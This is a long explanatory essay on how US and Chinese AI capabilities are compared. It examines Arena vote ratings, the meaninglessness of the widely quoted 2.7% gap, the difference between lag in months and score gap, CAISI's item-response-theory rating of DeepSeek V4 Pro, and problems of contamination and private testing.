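# Do comparisons of national AI capabilities compare like with like?

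## How countries' AI is compared, and what "the same kind" means

Comparisons of national AI capabilities estimate how far one country's artificial intelligence (AI) is ahead of another's. Government testing centres, universities, market analysts and newspapers publish them, most often about the United States and China. They influence decisions about chip exports, the regulation of AI companies and whether to allow foreign models.

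Assessments from 2026 of the gap between US and Chinese AI seem hard to reconcile. In March the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats the gap as "effectively closed". The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed the Chinese company DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In July Axios covered the release of Kimi K3, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*.

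Later estimates also varied. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. These figures use different units and cover different models at different dates. Estimates for a single date also depend on the metric. SPAR, a research programme, compared three metrics in March 2026 and found that the size of the US lead varied nearly fivefold among them.

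### Frontier models, open weights and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most comparisons of countries take the best model from each country and ignore less capable ones. They usually also ignore models that a company has finished but not released.

Every such model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights publicly, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or chosen partners. Users can adapt an open-weight model to their needs, but they can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The UK government's AI Security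 Institute (AISI) describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while frontier US models remain closed. Epoch AI points out that the US-China gap therefore closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models in general. Its own data include exceptions from both countries. The Chinese company Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its service, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025.

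A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs to fix in real software or puzzles. A held-out benchmark is one whose makers keep it private, so that models cannot have trained on it. Models that score about the same on one benchmark can score very differently on another, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. On PortBench, a held-out benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

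### The yardsticks

Published comparisons of countries rest on five main kinds of evidence.

- Users' votes: on Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes yield a rating for each model.
- Benchmark indexes: an index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, either with weights that its makers choose or with a statistical method that estimates them from the results.
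- Lag in months: this is the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best one now.
- Counts: analysts add up a country's research papers, patents or industrial robots.
- Surveys of use: researchers ask people or companies whether and how they use AI.

Traffic records are another way to measure use. China Daily reported that one DeepSeek model handled more tokens (short pieces of text) than any other model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, with about 85 trillion in thirty days.

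News coverage often mixes different kinds of measures. Rogelberg (2026), in *Fortune*, cited both the shrinking gap in Arena ratings and China's lead in patents, publications and robots as evidence about a single American lead. An Arena rating describes one model, whereas a patent count describes the activity of thousands of organisations, and a country may do well on either without the other. Even two counts can differ widely. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), China accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings but 23.2% of its AI publications.

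An index's results also depend on how it weights its tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight in the Intelligence Index, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The blogger regards the index as a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. A country whose developers concentrate on coding agents will look stronger on such an index than on one that gives more weight to mathematics.

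### The rating scale

Arena and CAISI both report results on a scale that comes from chess. Only differences on this scale have a meaning. If one model's rating exceeds another's by D points, then

odds in favour of the stronger model = 10^(D/400).

A difference of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one.

| Difference D | Odds | Probability that the stronger model wins a vote |
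|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

In March 2026, for instance, the top closed model on Arena led the top open-weight model by 49 points, according to Stanford HAI. Under the formula, the closed model would win about 57% of votes between the two, excluding ties. In August 2024, the lead was 7 points, which comes to 51% of votes.

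When the ratings come from benchmarks, D in the same formula also determines how much higher one model's odds of solving a given task are than the other's. Suppose the weaker model solves a hard task 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times those odds, 10 to 4, and solves it about 71% of the time. On an easier task, which the weaker model solves 90% of the time, the same 400 points raise success only to about 99%. The same rating difference can therefore produce a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard test and 9 on an easy one.

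Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions. Ratings from separate systems are not interchangeable. Arena's ratings are based on which answers people preferred, and CAISI's on which tasks models solved, so a 100-point difference describes different events on the two scales even though the arithmetic is the same.

### Score gap and lag in months

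The score gap is the difference between two models' scores at one date. The lag is how many months one model is behind the other. The two don't have to move together, though people often use them as if they did.

Country X leads country Y by 60 rating points. X starts the first year at 1,000 points, and during that year both countries gain 10 points a month. In the second year, both gain 20 points a month.

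| | X's best score | Y's best score | Score gap | When X had Y's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 1,120 | 1,060 | 60 | End of June, year 1 | 6 months |
| End of year 2 | 1,360 | 1,300 | 60 | End of September, year 2 | 3 months |

The lag has halved even though Y has not gained any points on X, and a head-to-head vote between their best models would come out just as before. A headline that Y had "halved the gap" would be accurate only if the gap were measured in months. The lag can also grow while the scores stay the same. If neither country releases anything for three months, the score gap stays at 60, but the lag grows by three months because more time has passed since X had Y's score.

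Some real comparisons give the gap in both months and points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by 8 points on its index. The index uses its own units, so the 400-point rule does not apply to it. Other comparisons give only the lag. In AISI's tests of hacking and other cyber capabilities, two recent open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It is harder to tell whether the scores also drew closer, because faster progress by the leading models shortens the lag even if the gap in scores stays the same, and AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability among closed models in April 2026.

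The word "behind" is also ambiguous. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Only the backward-looking gap is a measurement, because the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's future pace. In the example above, Y will need three months to reach 1,360 points if it keeps gaining 20 a month, but six if its pace falls to 10. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking. They are also less exact than they sound, because the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's releases, and the analyst must pick one of them or draw a smooth line through both.

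### Three questions for every comparison

Clear units do not make a comparison fair. Whether the things compared are of the same kind depends on three separate questions.

A chatbot and a factory robot are different types of system, but two language models can also differ greatly. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but used the US models through online services. For the capability tests, it also used versions of three US models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, though the public gets a different system.

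Release habits also affect the measured lag between countries. scaling01 notes that Anthropic launched a model named Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but that its employees had had access to a model of that name since February 24. If the leading developer holds a finished model for six weeks and a rival releases its own at once, the lag measured from release dates is six weeks shorter than the lag measured from completion dates.

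A fair comparison needs a test that measures the same thing, in the same way, in each group, a condition that specialists in educational testing call measurement invariance. A mathematics paper full of long English sentences does not meet this condition when half the pupils are still learning English, because for them it is partly a reading test. Language matters for AI models too. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, which an English-only benchmark would not show.

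A more common worry is that a developer has prepared its model for the test. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the policy analyst Giulia Neaher compares distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to schools that teach pupils to pass tests without understanding the subject. The blogger gleech has also raised the possibility that Chinese models do worse on unseen tasks than their scores suggest. GLM-5.2 gives some support to this. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own held-out software benchmark. But SPAR found that, across 194 results it could check, developers' own figures were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. An equal bias would raise scores on both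 sides and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

American and Chinese developers may not be trying to build the same thing. According to ChinaTechNews, Bloomberg Intelligence describes American developers as using plentiful chips to maximize performance, and Chinese developers as taking a leaner approach that may give up some performance. Zhang Yaqin speaks of China finding its own way in efficiency, open-source development and industrial applications. If these descriptions are right, a ranking by peak performance judges Chinese developers by a goal they have partly set aside, and a ranking by price does the same to American developers. But it is hard to tell developers' aims from their constraints. DW links the Chinese preference for "good enough" technology to US limits on chip exports, and a company that builds small models because it lacks chips may still have the same goals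 as its rivals.

A comparison can pass on one of these questions and fail on another. For example, two open-weight models for programmers match in system and aim, but if one was trained on the benchmark's answers, the test measures skill in one and partly memory in the other. A held-out reasoning test may work equally well on an expensive closed model and a cheap open-weight one, in which case it supports a claim about reasoning but not about which developer came closer to its own goal. Two companies may also pursue the same goal and face the same test, while one submits its best model and the other keeps its best in-house.

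## The chatbot leaderboard and the 2.7 percent gap

The 2.7% gap in Stanford HAI's index comes from the voting website Arena. The site began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. By November 22, 2026, it had collected 9.2 million votes on 428 models for its main text leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

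Arena rates models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak ones. It can also compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If model A wins 60% of votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, each has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, so A should win 69% of their votes. The predicted result between the best US model and the best Chinese one therefore depends partly on votes about other models.

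Voters also tend to prefer longer answers with more headings, lists and bold type. Arena estimates how much these features raise a model's chance of winning and removes that effect from the ratings, a correction it calls style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one group of voters favoured whichever answer was on the left, so Arena added a term to its calculation to correct for this. It also discards votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

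This design has strengths as a comparison of countries. Both models in a contest receive the same prompt, and a voter who does not know which company made an answer cannot easily favour one country. The leaderboard includes open-weight and closed models from both countries. Users write new prompts every day, so a developer cannot train on a fixed list of questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise Arena at length in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but they credit it with covering open-ended uses that multiple-choice exams had missed.

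### The US lead from 2023 to 2026

Stanford HAI compared each country's top-rated model at each date, with style control on. The table below adds Arena's November 2026 leaderboard and shows each gap as a predicted share of votes, excluding ties.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, over 1,300 | ChatGLM-6B, under 1,000 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
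| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | between 1,481 and 1,493 | 34 to 46 | 55% to 57% |

The last row gives a range because Arena's overview page lists scores only for the top fifteen models and for those with the best score at their price. The top fifteen are all from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the fifteenth has 1,493 points. The highest score the page lists for a Chinese model is 1,481, for MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi.

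The gap has nearly disappeared compared with 2023, but it has grown from 5 points to 39 since February 2025. Stanford HAI called it "effectively closed" after that growth. In the same list of highlights, Stanford HAI described the gap between closed and open-weight models as "reopened", citing a 49-point lead. A 49-point lead corresponds to 57% of votes, and a 39-point lead to 56%. Both gaps had been close to zero at some point in the previous two years, so the numbers don't account for calling one closed and the other reopened.

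The March lead was small but probably not due to sampling error. In Arena's table of February 26, 2026, the top US model had 1,503 points (±8) and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,470 (±9). If the two errors are independent, the lead was 33 points (±12), which means the US model would be expected to win between 53% and 56% of head-to-head votes. A 5-point lead, like the one in February 2025, would be well within margins of this size.

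Style control, Arena's correction for answer length and formatting, also affects the result. In an undated Arena table from the second half of 2026 without it, the best US model led the best Chinese one by 27 points, which corresponds to winning 54% of votes between the two. This could mean Chinese models gain more from long or heavily formatted answers, but the table may also come from a different month than the November leaderboard.

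The mix of prompts has changed as well. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into blind contests. These contests involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding, so the March and November ratings come from somewhat different tests, although Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both months.

The November leaderboard also shows the gap in months, and by that measure China looks much further behind than the score gap suggests. Arena first listed Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and more than nine months later it still rated the model above every Chinese one. China was therefore at least nine months behind on the same website that supplied the evidence for a closed gap. A small score gap can correspond to a long lag because Arena's top scores rise slowly. The best US rating rose by only 24 points between March and November, so a deficit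 of a few dozen points takes a long time to make up.

### Why 2.7% has no meaning

The 2.7 percent is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Dividing one rating by another makes sense only if zero on the scale means no ability, as zero kilograms means no weight. Arena's zero is arbitrary, because only the differences between ratings affect the predicted share of votes. Adding the same number to every rating would change the percentage but not those predictions.

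| Change to every rating | US model | Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in percent | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 39 | 61% | 55.6% |

Temperature works the same way. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as one at 10, because the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit.

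On Arena's current scale, percentages make almost any gap look small. A model that won ten votes against Dola-Seed for every one it lost would lead it by 400 points, a gap of 27%. Even the lowest-rated of the 316 models on the leaderboard in February 2026, an early system from Stability AI, had 953 points.

The choice of denominator adds a smaller inconsistency. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text. The first figure divides the 49-point lead by the higher rating, and the second divides it by the lower one.

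News coverage widely repeated the 2.7% figure. Rogelberg reported both that figure and the 39 points, which were more useful because a reader can convert them into a share of votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages may not have this fault. The Next Web describes the 6% for June 2026 as a gap on "top AI benchmarks", down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The article mentions LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions have checkable answers and whose scores are percentages of a maximum. Those scores have a real zero, so it makes sense to divide one by another. But neither The Next Web nor China Daily, which reported the figure of about 3% in October, explains which scores Bloomberg Intelligence used or how it turned them into a percentage gap.

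The missing formula matters even for scores with a real zero. Suppose a US model solves 80% of tasks and a Chinese model solves 75%. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the Chinese model solves about 6% fewer tasks and fails 25% more tasks. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as "the gap".

China Daily's article cites Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% and Stanford HAI's 2.7% a few paragraphs apart, as if they confirmed each other. The two figures probably come from different kinds of data, and the two series followed different trends. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap fell from 15% early in the year to 3% by October, while Arena's was about as wide in November as in March.

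### What the votes measure

Arena introduces its text leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The ratings measure this fairly directly, because they are based on people submitting their own requests and choosing which of two replies they prefer. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison calls this "vibes-based evaluation".

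Everyday requests include a good deal of technical work. Arena classes a third of the votes, about 3.1 million, under software and IT. Expert-level prompts are rarer, making up 5.5% of the total when Arena introduced a separate ranking for them in November 2025. Arena reported that these prompts separated models more sharply than ordinary ones.

An overall rating can hide such differences. Suppose two models split the votes evenly on three-quarters of all prompts, because both answers are good enough, and the US model wins 72% of votes on the hardest quarter. Its overall share is then a little over 55%, about the same as in March 2026. A slight advantage on every prompt would produce the same rating, but the difference matters greatly to someone who needs help only with the hardest prompts.

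Voters who ask about a drug interaction or a tax rule also often do not know which of two answers is right, so a fluent wrong answer may win. A quick vote on two replies does not test whether a model can work for hours on a large program without losing track of the task.

The ratings of Anthropic's models suggest that votes can fail to reflect large differences in ability. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Claude Fable 5.2, released about nine months after it and far more capable on difficult tasks, had 1,502. If votes barely distinguish between these two, a small gap between a US model and a Chinese one is weak evidence of their relative abilities on such tasks. Developers may also have focused recently on coding and long tasks more than on chat, which would also keep the ratings close together.

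Arena has since added other measures, including Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 and ranks models on longer tasks that involve tools. It bases the rankings on signals such as file downloads, retries and user disapproval.

A ranking by rating alone also leaves out price. Arena put the median cost of a task at 9 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 1 cent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was rated 46 points lower. A user who pays for millions of answers could reasonably choose MiMo-V2.6-Pro, even though it loses 57% of the votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. Five of the ten models with the best score for their cost were Chinese.

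### Private tests and unequal data

Blind voting does not guarantee that companies compete on equal terms. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025.

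This practice can raise a rating even if none of the versions is better than the others. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of many ratings is probably too high. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different sizes for it, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

They also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is almost exactly the US lead of March 2026, although the margins of error overlap within each pair.

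Access to data was also unequal. Companies can collect the prompts that Arena's users send to their models, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data. Some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. When they increased its share of the training mix from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved only slightly.

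LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that the large simulated gains depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also objects that a gain on ArenaHard is not a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

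Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the private-testing effect, because the simulated figures depend on an assumption about how much versions differ. Its reply on data access is weaker. LMArena says that all developers may submit models, but that does not make their shares of the data equal. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in after release.

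Singh and colleagues grouped models by company and licence rather than by country, but the companies that benefited most in their data were American. If the same advantages persisted into 2026, they raised US ratings more than Chinese ones, and the 39-point lead overstates how much users preferred the best US model. Even LMArena's 11 points would be more than a quarter of that lead. Stanford HAI cites the study three pages after its US-China chart and warns that a high ranking on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

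## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, unlike Arena, bases its ratings on solved tasks. It is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model it placed about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI reported on May 1 that this was the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

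### Benchmarks and budgets

The test covered nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, except in the last row, which gives ratings on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
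| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
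| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Rating | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% in cyber is an estimate, because CAISI used results from only part of that benchmark. SWE-Bench Verified contains real bugs from public software projects. In PortBench, the held-out test, a model rewrites a program in another language. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond contain science questions up to doctoral level. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a non-public set of its tasks that only a few outside parties may have seen. The three mathematics tests have 143 competition problems in total, all at an advanced high-school level.

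In the software and cyber tests, the models worked as agents. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, repeatedly calls the model, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. CAISI used the same simple scaffold for every model and limited the text each could process per task to 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. An output token counts in full. Each distinct input token counts as 23% of a token, and every input token, repeats included, adds another 2%. Repeats matter because the scaffold sends the agent's earlier work back to the model at each step. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens and receives 10 million input tokens, 200,000 of them distinct, uses 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 546,000 weighted tokens, which is over the SWE-Bench limit.

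The token limits stop a model from scoring higher by working longer. But because they count tokens rather than dollars, a cheaper model gains nothing from its low price. Using the same scaffold for every model can also favor some models over others. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of SWE-Bench Verified in which one model's score could vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on the scaffold. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of its scaffold and token limits.

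### From solved tasks to a rating

CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory to turn thousands of successes and failures into one rating per model. Psychologists developed this method for exams, where it estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability, θ (theta), and each task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

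p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each unit of ability above the difficulty multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A computer estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. A task gets a high δ if most models fail it, and a model gets a high θ if it solves tasks that others fail. On the rating scale, one unit of θ is about 174 points.

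GPT-5.5's rating is 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds are then about 0.28 to 1, so it should solve the task about 22% of the time. Such a task has a difficulty rating of about 1,020, which is about 240 points below GPT-5.5's rating and 220 above DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If the errors in the two models' ratings are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to odds 11 to 18 times as high.

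This is the one-parameter version of the theory, also known as the Rasch model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls it the simplest version because it estimates only ability and difficulty. A two-parameter version also estimates how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones, and a three-parameter version adds the chance of a lucky guess. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) compared all three versions on AI benchmarks and also chose the Rasch model.

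The number of test-takers is a weaker point, since CAISI had 35 models and exam boards have thousands of students. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that estimation tools built for large benchmarks can produce unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* reports that estimates of task difficulty are poor with 30 test-takers. The models' ratings should be more reliable than the difficulty estimates, because each rating uses results from hundreds of tasks and each difficulty estimate uses at most 35 results. CAISI's ratings and Epoch AI's index also both rely on the assumption that one scale fits models from both countries.

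### Where the eight months come from

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line for each country through its successive best models. The lines use 16 benchmarks, including seven not in the table above, and the US line is about eight months ahead.

If GPT-5's rating was close to 800, the best US rating rose by about 460 points in eight months, or more than 50 points a month. Arena's top rating rises far more slowly, so a gap of about 40 points on Arena represents at least nine months of progress.

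At that pace, the margin of error in DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating is worth about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters far more.

### Close in mathematics, far behind on other tests

On OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, a difference of about one problem on a 30-problem test. The two models tied on PUMaC 2024. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on PortBench (44% to 78%) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% to 79%).

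Some of this contrast is a ceiling effect. When both models solve nearly every problem, a test cannot show how much better one of them is. The mathematics results therefore show that both models can do problems of this level, but not that they are equal at mathematics in general.

A gap of 460 points, or a 14-fold difference in odds, fits the harder tests well, although it sounds larger than the difference between 78% and 44%. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and GPT-5.5 solves 99% of them, and the other half are hard and it solves 60%. With one-fourteenth the odds of solving each task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 88% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The averages would be about 80% and 49%, close to the results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A 460-point gap could produce the SWE-Bench Verified scores of 81% and 74% only if nearly all the tasks were either so easy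 that both models solved them or so hard that neither did. The single rating is a compromise between tests that imply a large gap and tests that imply a small one.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, their scores were half a point apart. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5%, so open weights alone do not explain Kimi K2 Thinking's weak result.

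Most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are what one would expect from any model of its general ability, so it is doubtful that they show a Chinese specialty in mathematics or a Chinese weakness in long practical tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper US model, scored within three percentage points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks that both completed, including SWE-Bench Verified (73% against 74%) and PortBench (41% against 44%). DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly stronger only in mathematics, by three to seven points.

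### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave two months

According to DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both models had come out about two months earlier, so by these results the lag was about two months rather than eight.

DeepSeek had chosen different benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, includes a rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces that would rank the model 23rd among human competitors. It also includes tests of formal mathematics, where the model matched or exceeded earlier systems, and of using a wide range of tools. Some results were less flattering. In a test of finding information in very long texts, the model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also wrote that V4 Pro and other open models still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents.

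CAISI's own scores could also have supported a two-month lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics tests and FrontierScience, and one point lower on GPQA Diamond. Someone who looked only at science and mathematics would have rated the two models as level. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points higher because of the cyber, software and abstract reasoning tests. DeepSeek's results and CAISI's can therefore both be accurate.

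Contamination is another possible reason for the difference. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both. Contamination of the public tests would produce this pattern, but so would harder tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Its score fell 30 points from SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell 32. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had memorised many more public answers than GPT-5.4 mini, its score should have fallen noticeably more. The scores do not rule out contamination that affected both models equally.

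CAISI illustrated the disagreement with two charts, one of DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and one of tests from CAISI's own suite. The second chart shows only tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US models, so the contrast looks starker than it does in the full table. The overall rating, however, uses the whole suite.

### Objections and replies

Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench result. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of the benchmark and a fuller account of its statistical method later. Some secrecy is unavoidable with a held-out benchmark. The public benchmarks offer a partial check, since anyone with the open-weight model can run them.

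The tester also has a stake in the result. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists the centre's duties, which include assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and representing US interests abroad. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

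It is less obvious which way this interest would push the numbers. A long Chinese lag helps officials who want to show that US policy is working, while a short one may help those who want tighter restrictions on Chinese models. Officials can also choose when to publish. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who favours such restrictions recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then "languished" inside the government for months.

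CAISI's main reply to suspicions of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by result. Only four of the nine had appeared in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier. The three with the largest gaps, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were all new. Adding harder tests was reasonable because leading models from both countries were already scoring about 90% on some of the old ones, but harder tests predictably widen a gap measured in percentage points.

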